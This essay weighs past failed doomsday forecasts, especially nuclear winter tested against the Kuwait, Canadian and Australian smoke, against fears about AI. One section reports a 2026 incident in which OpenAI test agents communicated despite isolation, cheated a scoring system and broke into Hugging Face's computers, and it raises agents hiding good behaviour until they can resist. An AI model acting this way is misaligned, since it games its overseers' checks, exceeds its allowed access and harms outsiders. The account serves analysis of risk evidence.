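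Tyler Austin Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, agrees with Lewis about the bomb. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (New York Times, 2024), he writes that fears about AI resemble an extinction panic of the 1920s. He says experts "ginned up" the fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, but that Cold War nuclear fear rested on "all-too-real threats". He is the mildest of the sceptics about AI, since he wants governments to take it seriously as an existential risk and objects mainly to fatalism.

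Others keep nuclear war on the list of failed apocalypses. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker groups it with overpopulation and resource shortages as an old fear, and counts AI among the newer ones. Bailey's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023) begins its history of bad prophecies with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who told *Playboy* in 1963 that humanity might well be extinct by the end of the century and put the odds at "about three to one against survival".

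None of these writers mentions nuclear winter by name when attacking fears about AI. Physics Today's *Chronic hype criticized in media warnings of catastrophe* (2012) reports that Matt Ridley put "nuclear winters" on a list of false alarms in Wired, between acid rain and the Y2K computer bug. But he was complaining about half a century of media alarmism rather than about AI. The more common comparison is with overpopulation. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) likens Yudkowsky to Ehrlich and predicts that history will prove him just as wrong. Landau-Taylor appears to be unusual, and perhaps alone, in using nuclear winter as an argument against AI risk.

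### Dated and conditional predictions

Overpopulation is a better example for the sceptics, because Ehrlich gave a date. He wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in famines in the 1970s. Reason's *The End of the World Is Still Not Nigh* notes that a later edition added "and 1980s". Both decades passed without famines on that scale.

Nuclear winter is a conditional prediction with no such date. Without a nuclear war, the summers since 1983 would have been ordinary whether or not the theory is true. It is a mistake to count either nuclear winter or the cobalt bomb as a failed prophecy alongside Ehrlich's famines.

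A conditional prediction can still fail if its condition is met, as Baldwin's did. He predicted that bombers would destroy European civilization in the next war, but that war began seven years later and European civilization survived it. Landau-Taylor can fairly include this prediction in his list. He could also add Russell's forecast, which had a deadline of 2000.

The more confident a forecast was, the more its failure should count against the forecaster. Russell's odds left a 25% chance of survival. Someone who had put survival at nearly 100% gave about four times as much probability to what happened, which is substantial evidence against Russell's judgement but doesn't refute it. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. If he means only slightly more than 10% and the decade passes safely, a sceptic who put the risk at zero will have done better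 by a ratio of only about 10 to 9. Landau-Taylor has some reason to be frustrated by forecasters who are this hard to prove wrong. But if the true chance were 10%, an honest forecaster would have to say so, and would usually look like an alarmist afterwards.

Nuclear winter can still help Landau-Taylor's case if the smoke from real fires is evidence against the models, or if the way the claim spread helps explain how alarms arise.

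### Missing extinctions and selected examples

Some sceptics argue from humanity's record of survival rather than from a list of failed predictions. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the base rate for human extinction is zero and proposes that estimates of existential threats from technology should start there. It admits that this is only mild comfort, because the past is a limited guide to the future.

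A more basic difficulty is survivorship. If humanity had gone extinct, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who consults the record will find no human extinctions, whether humanity has been safe all along or very lucky. This also affects the test of Russell's forecast, since only a surviving species could check it in 2000. Philosophers dispute exactly how far to discount such a record, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if someone could have observed a different result.

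The survivorship argument does not apply to the other failed predictions, however. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions of others would have noticed, and even a severe nuclear winter would probably leave witnesses. The argument applies only to predictions of extinction, which is what many people fear from AI. It makes the record less informative about those predictions, but it gives no reason to think that extinction is likely.

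The choice of examples is a wider problem. Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, attacked the whole form of argument in a post read aloud on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). The title refers to the argument that rulers once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and AI will be fine too. Alexander first replies that people have also worried about things that did happen. He then considers a better version of the argument, in which the coffee story is meant to remind listeners of many other false alarms. For this to work, he says, sceptics must show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, such as those about tobacco, and nobody has counted. He also thinks an example is worth very little when it comes from someone who looked only for examples on one side.

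Alexander admits that his own side does the same thing. He once admired Stuart Russell's anecdote about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But one expert's mistake about atoms is no better evidence about superintelligence than one mistaken fear of coffee.

Landau-Taylor's essay is much better than the coffee argument, because he offers several cases and explains why they recur. But he chose them by looking for apocalypses that didn't happen. Grist's *Apocalypse or bust*, a reply to Ridley's 2012 list, complained that the format made it impossible to judge each argument properly. Listing killer bees next to climate change lets the weak examples discredit the strong one.

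Covid can easily be cited on either side of the argument. Lewis's list includes a pundit's 2019 warning of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions, and he objects that Covid killed seven million over three years. The pundit's number was too high, but a deadly pandemic did arrive within about a year. *On AI Doom*, a 2026 newsletter post, cites Covid as a case where governments should have heeded a warning. Before the pandemic began, the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks in stock against an estimated need of 3.5 billion.

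### Disasters that warnings prevented

A prediction can also fail because people acted on it. Landau-Taylor gives an example himself when he says that industry solved the pollution problem and then explains that most wealthy countries mandated the necessary improvements in the 1970s. Those governments did much of what the alarmed environmentalists had asked. Clean rivers are therefore weak evidence that nobody needed to worry, even if the fear that pollution would make the Earth uninhabitable was absurd.

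Y2K is similar. Many people remember it as a hoax because computers kept working when the year 2000 arrived. *On AI Doom* reports estimates that repairs cost $300–600 billion and says that many systems would have failed without them, though it describes the public panic as overblown. Harper cites Winston Churchill's 1924 warning that new weapons might exterminate humanity. Governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare the following year, and armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War.

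This defence is open to abuse, since any failed prophet can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. It needs evidence that somebody removed the danger and that the warning was one of the reasons. The Y2K engineers can point to the repaired code. Churchill's case is weaker, because one event following another does not show that the first caused the second, and there were other ways to exterminate people besides gas. Lomborg (2025), a long-standing critic of environmental alarm, thinks that fear gets too much credit in general. He argues that rich countries cut air and water pollution through technology and then regulation, and that advocates rarely used fearmongering to promote these policies. If he is right, people solved a real problem without needing predictions of an apocalypse to motivate them.

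### How the base rate moves

These choices can greatly change the arithmetic. For example, none of these seven predictions from Landau-Taylor's history has come true: that bombers would end civilization, that fallout would sterilize the planet, that smoke would cause a nuclear winter, that overpopulation would cause collapse, that resources would run out, that pollution would poison the Earth, and that global warming would make it uninhabitable.

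The risk can be above zero even though none of the seven predictions came true, just as a driver can crash after seven safe drives. One simple correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If *s* predictions out of *n* came true, the estimate for the next one is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With zero out of seven, the estimate is 1/9, or about 11%.

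Fallout and nuclear winter should come off the list of failed apocalypses because there was no nuclear war to test them. An uninhabitably hot planet should come off too, because that fear was mostly about later in the century, which leaves four. Someone who thinks regulation prevented the worst of the pollution would also remove pollution, leaving three.

Lomborg would add many more failures. He cites a study that counted almost a hundred environmental doomsday predictions from the past half-century. Two-thirds of them set dates that have now passed without the predicted doom. That adds about 65 cases, although some must overlap with those already on the list.

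A person who fears AI could instead ask how often warnings of *mass death* come true. Warnings about the Second World War and Covid would then count as correct.

| Cases admitted | Number | Came true | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven predictions | 7 | 0 | 11% |
| Without the three untested ones | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| Also without pollution | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Those three plus Lomborg's expired predictions | about 68 | 0 | 1.4% |
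| Those three plus Covid, counting mass death | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The estimate ranges from 1.4% to 50% without any new information about AI. The 50% is a rate for mass death, which is much more common than the end of civilization, so it would be dishonest to quote it as a chance of extinction. The 1.4% is shaky because many of Lomborg's predictions probably repeat one another, and ten people predicting the same famine are closer to one failure than to ten. In the rows where nothing came true, the estimate depends entirely on the number of cases and the rule itself.

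*On AI Doom* proposes a stricter list, limited to cases in which scientists had serious and lasting fears of human extinction, and finds that only nuclear weapons qualify. The scientists who made the atomic bomb briefly worried about igniting the atmosphere, then calculated that this wouldn't happen. Experts never shared the public's fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole. That leaves one case, whose outcome people still dispute, so no base rate is worth calculating.

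### What a bias towards doom would prove

Sceptics can accept that some warnings are true and still argue, without relying on the count, that people are too fond of doom. Lewis thinks that frightening stories draw larger audiences than happy ones, and Pessimists Archive blames evolution for making humans see disaster where there is none. Landau-Taylor says that the demand for technological apocalypses exceeds the supply. If so, a doom story's popularity is poor evidence for it, because the story might well have become popular even if it were false.

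This is a fair point about evidence. Suppose that nine in ten real dangers cause widespread alarm, and that six in ten harmless technologies do too. Hearing the alarm should then multiply the odds of real danger by only 1.5. If just one in ten harmless technologies causes alarm, hearing it should multiply the odds by nine. Landau-Taylor's argument works only if something like the first case is true.

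His own history suggests the second. He says that trains, electric lights and mass production transformed daily life without causing any popular fear of apocalypse. He notes that even since 1945, several candidates, including self-replicating nanotechnology and particle accelerator accidents, never frightened the public much. Hundreds of other inventions never became candidates. He could answer that the appetite for doom grew only after the world wars, and that most inventions are too dull to satisfy it. But he can't show that people raise such alarms easily just by listing the ones they raised.

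Alexander also objects that people may have the opposite bias, towards ignoring dangers too unpleasant to think about. The preparations for Covid look more like an example of that. To get past these opposing biases, Collins and Collins, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, compare accurate and inaccurate predictions of doom to see what distinguishes them. Among other things, they check whether a warning comes with a solution that people can act on. Comparing predictions is more promising than counting failed ones, but a danger can be just as real when nobody knows what to do about it.

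The bias matters most to someone who knows only that many people are afraid. Once a reader has the actual argument, its popularity adds little, and whether it is flawed doesn't depend on earlier predictions of the end of the world. Some suspicion should remain, because a culture that enjoys doom will also produce clever arguments for it, and a mistake in a clever argument can go unnoticed for years. The argument about AI therefore deserves unusually careful checking, which is roughly what Landau-Taylor asks for.

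## The Kuwait oil fires, wildfire smoke and partial tests of a catastrophe

Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that the Kuwaiti and Canadian fires both contradicted the nuclear winter models. By his account, the Kuwaiti smoke of 1991 did not lift itself high into the atmosphere, while the Canadian smoke of 2017 did but cleared sooner than the models had forecast. Scientists who defend the nuclear winter hypothesis cite the Canadian smoke as confirmation. Both events are partial tests, and they bear on different steps between a burning city and a failed harvest.

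### The forecasts of January 1991

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990 and threatened to set fire to the country's 363 productive oil wells. On 22 January 1991, as the first wells burned, Sagan appeared on the ABC television programme Nightline. Zimmer (1992), in Discover magazine, quotes him as saying that the effects would be "very similar" to those of Tambora, the Indonesian volcano whose 1815 eruption led to a "year without a summer" in 1816. Sagan thought that crop failures and suffering like that year's were "in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere.

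Eight days later an op-ed in the Los Angeles Times, *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), made the same case at greater length and with more hedging. Tambora had thrown up far more material than the wells could, but its particles were transparent, while soot is so dark that a smaller amount could block about as much sunlight. The op-ed warned that the smoke might stretch over all of South Asia and perhaps cover 20% to 40% of the hemisphere, and that a single night of frost could destroy the Asian rice crop. It acknowledged that nobody could be certain of this, but argued that the danger was likely enough for both armies to change their plans. The smoke was not expected to climb high enough to damage the ozone layer, so even this forecast fell short of a nuclear winter.

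Sagan had worked on the problem with two other founders of the theory, Richard Turco and Paul Crutzen. Turco applied the methods he had used for nuclear war to smaller amounts of smoke. He found that much of it might rise on its own into the upper troposphere. Rain would gradually remove the smoke, but some people expected the fires to burn for three years and replace it. The Middle East might cool by as much as 5°F (about 3°C) on average. Turco told Zimmer that the smoke over the rest of the hemisphere would be so thin that "you wouldn't ever notice it in the sky".

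A veil that thin could still have caused a famine by weakening the monsoon. Every summer the Tibetan plateau heats up and the air above it rises. Moist air flows in from the ocean to replace it and drops rain on the farms of southern Asia. If smoke cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees, the rains might fail.

Other scientists disagreed before the results were known. Richard Small, at a Californian research company, assumed less smoke and expected most of it to rise only two miles. British and German teams predicted local cooling and a normal monsoon. Michael MacCracken's group at Livermore also expected little effect on global temperatures. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, he thought the worst plausible fires would make a cloud about as dirty as the air at Los Angeles airport on a bad day.

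Sagan's opponent on Nightline was S. Fred Singer, who had attacked nuclear winter in Nature seven years earlier. In a later account on the Independent Institute's website, Singer says that the smoke "rained out after a few days" and calls the theory "politics disguised as science". His remark about rain describes what happened and doesn't show what he had forecast, but he was on the right side of the Nightline argument.

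### What the aircraft measured

Iraqi troops damaged 749 wells, storage tanks and refineries as they fled in February, and 610 of these caught fire. Hobbs and Radke's *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (1992) reports findings from two research aircraft that flew through the smoke between 16 May and 12 June, when about 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day.

The smoke absorbed 75% to 80% of the sunlight over parts of the Gulf, and only about 10% got through where it was thickest. Bahrain had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4°C below normal, and Zimmer reports that Kuwait was sometimes 20°F (11°C) below normal. Hobbs and Radke agreed with Sagan that some places had experienced something like a nuclear winter on a small scale.

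The effects were small beyond the Gulf and insignificant for the global climate. The aircraft never found smoke above about 6 km, even after the smoke had travelled 1,600 km over two days, and the stratosphere there begins at about 13 km. The sun heated the smoke strongly, by about 25°C per day around noon, and the researchers saw some self-lofting. But stable layers of air over the region limited its rise, and the smoke spread out beneath them.

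The fires also gave off less soot than expected, about 3,400 tonnes a day, which was roughly a twentieth of what some worst-case predictions had assumed. The wells brought up salty water with the oil, so some plumes were white, and salt made up about 30% of the particles in the merged plume. Cloud droplets formed easily on these particles, although modellers had expected oily smoke to repel water. Rain probably removed the particles within days.

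The monsoon arrived, but the rain fell unevenly. Thomas Sullivan, a Livermore meteorologist, later ran a simulation in which the smoke drifted over parts of India that had received heavy rain. He wondered whether the smoke had made the rain fall early, leaving too little for regions farther north, where rainfall was 60% below normal. His suggestion still needed checking, and the effect would have been different from the one Sagan feared. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June put so much material into the stratosphere that it became hard to look for any lasting effect of the fires.

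### How far Kuwait counts against nuclear winter

Sagan's forecast of a disaster like 1816 was plainly wrong. The fires did not cause crop failures across South Asia, let alone the hemisphere. Iraq lit more fires than the op-ed had considered, so this forecast, unlike that of nuclear winter, cannot be excused on the ground that its condition was never met. Firefighters put out the last fires on 6 November, much sooner than expected, but hundreds were still burning when the summer began.

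Turco blamed some of the trouble on television, where "all the contingencies get dropped out" and a scientist is held to a single prediction. This is partly fair, since Sagan spoke for only about two minutes. But the op-ed had room for contingencies, and it still treated a threat to the food of hundreds of millions of people as likely enough to take into account in planning.

Critics go further and treat Kuwait as a refutation of nuclear winter itself. Their argument is reasonable, because the Kuwait forecast came from the same scientists, used the same methods and relied on the same self-lofting of smoke, and this time researchers could check it with aircraft.

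Defenders reply that the fires were too weak and too scattered. A firestorm's column of hot air can rise through a stable layer of the atmosphere. The Kuwaiti wells burned as hundreds of separate fires across the desert, and their plumes merged only downwind, after losing much of their heat. Hobbs and Radke likewise concluded that the fires were not intense enough to break through. The fires also produced far too little smoke. At the rate measured from the aircraft, a full year of burning would have produced about 1.2 Tg of soot, less than 1% of the 150 Tg that some modellers expect from a full-scale nuclear war. Turco told Zimmer that comparisons with nuclear winter "were irrelevant".

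This is largely right as a defence of nuclear winter, but it doesn't excuse the January forecast, because everyone knew then that the fires would be oil wells in a desert. Turco had already scaled down his calculation to fit them, and he still predicted that the smoke would rise higher than it did. The failed forecast should lower a reader's trust in the group's judgement about new cases, such as a nuclear war.

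Some of the measurements also bear directly on the nuclear winter calculations. The 1990 revision of TTAPS assumed that 3% to 10% of burning petroleum would turn into soot, averaging 6%, and that petroleum would supply about a third of all the soot in a nuclear war. The figure in the merged Kuwaiti plumes was only 0.3% to 0.6%. But bombs would mostly ignite stored oil, which burns in pools and produces more smoke than burning wells do. Hobbs and Radke measured two burning pools and got 1.6% and 2.8%. If about 2% were typical, the total soot in the 1990 calculation would fall by a little over a fifth. That correction is worth making, but it rests on a small sample and would not be enough to make a catastrophe minor.

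The merged Kuwaiti plume, however, absorbed a slightly larger share of the light it intercepted than the 1990 calculation had assumed for city smoke. The calculation assumed that city smoke would scatter 60% to 65% of this light and absorb the rest, but the plume scattered only 50% to 60%, even though it was paler than people had expected of burning oil.

The Kuwait oil fires were a test of how much soot burning oil makes, how easily rain removes it, and how cold the ground gets beneath thick smoke, but not of what happens to soot in the stratosphere, because none of the smoke got there.

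### The Canadian smoke of 2017

On 12 August 2017, heat from a group of wildfires in British Columbia produced five huge thunderclouds almost at once, which carried smoke to the bottom of the stratosphere. Yu, Toon and colleagues, in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (2019), report that the smoke, tracked by satellite, rose from 12 km to 23 km within two months and remained detectable for more than eight months.

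The team compared these observations with climate model simulations. The best match used 0.3 Tg of smoke, of which 2% (about 0.006 Tg) was soot and the rest was organic material. Without heating by the soot, the simulated smoke drifted towards the pole and sank out of the stratosphere. The smoke rose to only 18 km when soot made up 1% of it, and to 25 km when soot made up 5%.

Brian Toon, a TTAPS author, and Alan Robock, another leading nuclear winter researcher, were on the team. In the university's press release, *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), Toon says scientists had predicted such a rise in the 1980s and were now observing it for the first time. Robock found it "exciting to get confirmation".

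The match between model and smoke is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody had measured the soot in this plume directly. The researchers tried several proportions of soot and kept the one that reproduced the plume's climb, so the model could hardly have missed the height by much. The 2% figure for soot has some independent support, because earlier measurements of smoke from a Californian wildfire had found a similar proportion. The more convincing result is that smoke without soot would not have climbed like this at all.

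Landau-Taylor's objection concerns how long the smoke lasted. The amount in the stratosphere took about 150 days to fall to a little over a third of what it had been, whereas the standard model predicted about 250 days, so the smoke cleared 40% sooner. If nuclear smoke also cleared 40% sooner than modellers expect, farmers would lose fewer harvests.

But the 250-day lifetime came from a run in which only winds and mixing could remove smoke. The real smoke also reacted with ozone or sunlight, which slowly destroyed its organic material. Soot resists these reactions, so the Canadian smoke, which was 98% organic, could shrink while the soot inside it survived. Yu and colleagues matched the observed lifetime by adding a chemical reaction to the model, although they had to choose its speed to fit the observations, much as they had chosen the share of soot.

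Most nuclear winter studies had left out the organic material because it was expected to vanish almost immediately, but it lasted longer than that. Landau-Taylor is right that the standard model overestimated the smoke's lifetime, but the missing 100 days are weak evidence that soot from cities would clear any faster. Toon acknowledged that the cooling in a nuclear winter might be somewhat shorter than the models had predicted, and said that the work was continuing.

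The height of the smoke is a bigger gap in the evidence. Modellers expect the sootier smoke of burning cities to climb to 50 km or more, but the Canadian smoke stopped at 23 km. In the model, it stopped there because it contained only a small amount of soot, but nobody has observed smoke rising to 50 km.

### The Australian smoke of 2019 to 2020

Two years later, bushfires in south-eastern Australia provided a larger test, sending smoke into the stratosphere on New Year's Eve 2019 and again on 4 January. In *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex*, Khaykin, Legras and colleagues (2020) estimated the smoke's mass at about 0.4 ± 0.2 Tg. They put this at nearly three times the 2017 mass, though they used a lower figure for the Canadian smoke than Yu and colleagues did.

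The densest patch of smoke became a bubble about 1,000 km wide. Sunlight heated the smoke and set the air around it spinning, which kept the bubble together for more than 13 weeks while it travelled 66,000 km. Its centre rose from an altitude of 16 km to 33 km, and its top reached 36 km.

This supports the idea that more soot rises higher, but the comparison with Canada is imperfect because spinning air also helped the Australian smoke rise by keeping it concentrated. The Australian smoke was also a test of how much smoke dims sunlight. Khaykin and colleagues calculated that it disturbed the Earth's energy balance more than any other wildfire on record and about as much as a moderate volcanic eruption, which is far too little to ruin a harvest.

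| Event | How high the smoke went | Steps it tested | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1991 | No higher than about 6 km | Soot from burning oil; removal by rain; cooling under thick smoke | Little soot, quick removal, marked local cooling |
| Canada, 2017 | From 12 km to 23 km | Self-lofting; lifetime in the stratosphere | It rose as predicted but lasted 40% less long than in the standard model |
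| Australia, 2019–20 | From 16 km to 33 km (centre of the main bubble) | Self-lofting with more smoke; dimming of sunlight | A higher rise, with dimming like that from a moderate eruption |

None of the three shows whether burning cities would put enough soot into the stratosphere to matter, the step scientists dispute most. Forests have a different fuel load from modern cities, and oil wells have hardly anything in common with either.

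### Partial tests of the fear about AI

The closest thing to such an event for AI happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

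OpenAI had intended about 1,200 agents to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), of the safety organisation Redwood Research, says in his own summary that within hours the agents found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating.

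This is strong evidence for one step of the misalignment argument. The agents pursued something their developers did not want, acted outside the limits OpenAI had set, and did real damage to an outsider. People who fear AI had long argued that a system would seek whatever access its goal required, however dull the goal. Here the goal was apparently a better test score. This kind of behaviour has now been seen outside thought experiments, just as self-lofting has been seen outside models.

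A sceptic can still object that OpenAI had given these agents a hacking test, so their hacking is less surprising than if they had been answering customers' emails. This resembles the defenders' reply about Kuwait, that we learn little from a test whose conditions are too unlike the thing we fear. The reply is weaker here, because nobody had asked the agents to organise themselves or to attack a real company. But it leaves open how often agents would do such things in ordinary work.

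The incident did not test whether an AI system could take control and keep it. Within weeks, three investigators were at OpenAI's premises, where they spent six days in total studying what the agents had done. Their report concentrates on 7 to 13 July, but mentions that OpenAI has also described earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure. The compromise sounds closer to what people fear, since a system that controlled its developer's computers might be able to prevent the developer from shutting it down. Even so, OpenAI was able to describe the break-in at a conference afterwards, which is far from a permanent loss of control.

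The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions that METR thinks outside researchers should examine after such incidents. One is whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave. If so, the developer might be able to correct the problem, as climate modellers can correct a figure for soot. If the behaviour appears under many kinds of training, it is a much worse sign for more capable systems. METR also asks whether an agent would have been willing to do something more serious in other circumstances. People most want to know this, but the incident alone cannot settle it.

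One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get. There is good evidence that it was a major warning shot. Whether it will be the last depends on how quickly AI systems improve and how they behave once they are more capable, and we cannot learn either from 1,200 agents in July.

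### Above and below the threshold

Nuclear winter researchers have only ever had partial tests of their models. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Brian Toon on Nuclear Winter, Asteroids, Volcanoes, and the Future of Humanity* (2022), Toon agrees with the host that wildfires have in a sense confirmed the models, but he says a full-scale nuclear war would be about a thousand times as large as a Canadian forest fire.

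The gap is even wider for soot, which does most of the heating. Toon expects such a war to produce 150 Tg of soot, 25,000 times the amount in the Canadian smoke, which contained about 0.006 Tg. The small case is still informative because sunlight and soot should interact the same way at both scales. But a model that is right about a thin plume can be wrong about how a vast one would change the winds that carry it.

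Toon also draws evidence from a much larger event, the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. He thinks the fires that followed put about 15,000 Tg of soot into the air, a hundred times as much as a nuclear war would, and that the darkness helped cause a mass extinction. A nuclear war would fall between the forest fire and the asteroid, which is a very wide range. The asteroid also did other damage, but it gives modellers a case in which the sky went dark. Nobody has a similar case for AI, because no AI system has ever taken lasting control of anything important.

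A harmless result from a small test can therefore be misleading. Someone who watched the Kuwaiti smoke in 1991 might have concluded that smoke never lifts itself very far, but that smoke was trapped under a layer of stable air. The Canadian smoke started above such a layer and did lift itself far. Similarly, people regained control after the July attack, but this is weak evidence that they could do so against agents far better at hiding and copying themselves. Unlike smoke, such agents might also behave well for as long as they had no hope of resisting successfully.

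An alarming result can also mislead. Sagan was right that soot absorbs sunlight and rises as it heats up, but he overestimated how much the Kuwait smoke would harm Asia's rice crops. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were willing to break into a company's computers for the sake of a test. That does not show that more capable agents would try to take control from people permanently, or that they would succeed.

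## The 2025 National Academies report and whether the warning held up

The fires in Kuwait, Canada and Australia tested only some steps of nuclear winter, so whether the warning held up depends on which part of it we consider. Sagan and his colleagues made four claims that people now tend to accept or reject together: that soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, that a nuclear war would put enough soot there, that famine would follow, and that humanity might die out. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

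The National Academies' June 2025 review is the best recent guide, and the body's first study of its kind since 1985. Its committee had links to both sides of the scientific argument. Nicole Lovenduski of the University of Colorado had published with Toon and Robock, while Katherine Lundquist works at the Livermore weapons laboratory. The committee reviewed existing research and ran no simulations of its own, so the numbers people quote for nuclear winter come from other studies.

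### The modern estimates

Most of the numbers come from a group led by Alan Robock at Rutgers University and Brian Toon at the University of Colorado. The best-known death tolls are in a 2022 paper in Nature Food by Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues. For six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, they used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have. They then estimated how many people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year.

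The table gives three of their six cases. The temperatures come from related climate studies by Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020), Toon and colleagues (2019) and Robock and colleagues (2007).

| War | Soot | Fall in global average temperature | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 Tg | about 1.8°C | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 37 Tg | about 5°C | 2.1 billion |
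| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 Tg | 7–8°C | 5.3 billion |

The explosions themselves would kill far fewer people, about 27 million in the smallest of these wars and 360 million in the largest. The Arms Control Association quotes the group's finding that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the planet at least as much as the coldest part of the last ice age.

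Xia and colleagues calculated what would happen if 5 or 150 Tg of soot reached the upper atmosphere. They assumed those amounts, so their results are not evidence that a war would put that much soot there.

### What soot does in the stratosphere

Studies largely agree that a large amount of smoke high in the atmosphere would cool the whole planet substantially, according to the Arms Control Association. The National Academies committee called scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust" but had much less confidence in their ability to simulate fires or societies. In 2019, Coupe and colleagues put 150 Tg of soot into a newer climate model than the one their group had used in 2007, and both models produced a nuclear winter.

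Later research has supported the mechanism in TTAPS but replaced its forecast. The 1983 paper predicted a plunge far below freezing that would ease within months. In the modern simulations, the temperature falls less sharply, reaches its lowest point two or three years after the war, and takes more than a decade to recover. The height of the soot explains much of the difference. According to the National Academies, only about 3.5 Tg of the soot from urban fires in TTAPS reached the stratosphere. The modern simulations start with far more soot near the stratosphere and simulate sunlight lifting it.

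Researchers have not settled how long the cold would last. The National Academies committee notes that some simulations treated the smoke as pure black carbon, which rises very fast and stays up longer than a mixture would. Black carbon made up only about 2.5% of the Australian wildfire smoke. Smoke from cities would probably contain more, but nobody has established how much. Another known error may have the opposite effect. The climate model used in several of the studies appears to move air out of the stratosphere sooner than measurements suggest, so it could be removing the soot too early.

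### The dispute with Los Alamos

Scientists disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The National Academies committee calculates a fire's emissions by multiplying the same four factors as TTAPS, which makes it easier to see where two studies differ.

Suppose that 100 bombs each burn 12 square kilometres, roughly the area of the Hiroshima firestorm, that all the fuel burns, and that 2% of it becomes soot. The fires would make about 3.8 Tg of soot with a fuel load of 160 kilograms per square metre, but about 0.24 Tg with 10 kilograms per square metre. The difference in how much soot reaches the stratosphere would be even larger, because a fire with less fuel gives off less heat, so its smoke stays lower and rain washes it out.

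Both fuel loads appear in the scientific literature. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the smaller war between India and Pakistan. They modelled the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, whereas the Rutgers and Colorado group had usually started its climate models with the soot already high in the air. Reisner's team used a fuel load of about 10 kilograms per square metre and argued that Indian and Pakistani cities contain too much concrete to burn as Hiroshima and Hamburg did. Very little soot reached the stratosphere in their simulation, and they concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely.

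Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in the same journal that Reisner's team at Los Alamos had assumed too little fuel. The team answered with a simulation that used about 726 kilograms of fuel per square metre, more than four times the figure a German fire chief reported for Hamburg. This time the model produced a firestorm, with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere. Some defenders of nuclear winter take this result as a sign that something is wrong with the Los Alamos model.

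The firestorms in Hamburg and Hiroshima don't settle how high smoke from a nuclear war would rise. The National Academies committee cites an estimate that the smoke over Hamburg rose 9 to 12 km, around the height where the stratosphere begins at that latitude, and says that estimates for Hiroshima are uncertain. It also says that smoke could rise higher than a simple model suggests, because water vapour condenses as moist air rises and cools, releasing heat that can lift a plume by several kilometres. But the same water can form rain that washes soot out, and most plume models cannot yet represent all of these processes.

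Wagman and colleagues (2020), a group at the Livermore weapons laboratory that included Lundquist, made the most useful contribution to the argument. When they simulated a fuel load of 10 kilograms per square metre, the smoke stayed low, rain removed it, and the global climate hardly changed. With 160 kilograms, enough smoke rose to cool the planet. They could therefore get either side's result by changing the fuel load.

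### How much fuel a city holds

The National Academies committee collected widely varying estimates of fuel load. An inventory from 1991 puts the average for American cities, including open space, at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre, and the average for industrial districts at 44. TTAPS assumed 100 for city centres, and an older source gives values as high as 625. A survey of homes in Kanpur, India, found an average of 30, but it covered only floor area inside buildings. Including streets would lower the figure for the whole district, while extra storeys would raise it.

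A firestorm is thought to need about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. That threshold comes from a 1965 study, which also required half the buildings to be burning at once, a light wind and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. The fuel threshold is the study's estimate for Hiroshima, which had less fuel than the other firestorms it considered. Most climate studies nevertheless assume that every bomb starts a firestorm, and the National Academies committee did not know of any that had applied these conditions.

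This is a fair criticism of the Rutgers and Colorado group. An average American city falls below the threshold, although its densest districts may not. Toon's earlier method also assigned 11 tonnes of burnable material to each resident, but a study of Washington, DC, found that the figure ranged from about 3 to 38 tonnes depending on the district. The choice of target could therefore matter as much as the number of bombs.

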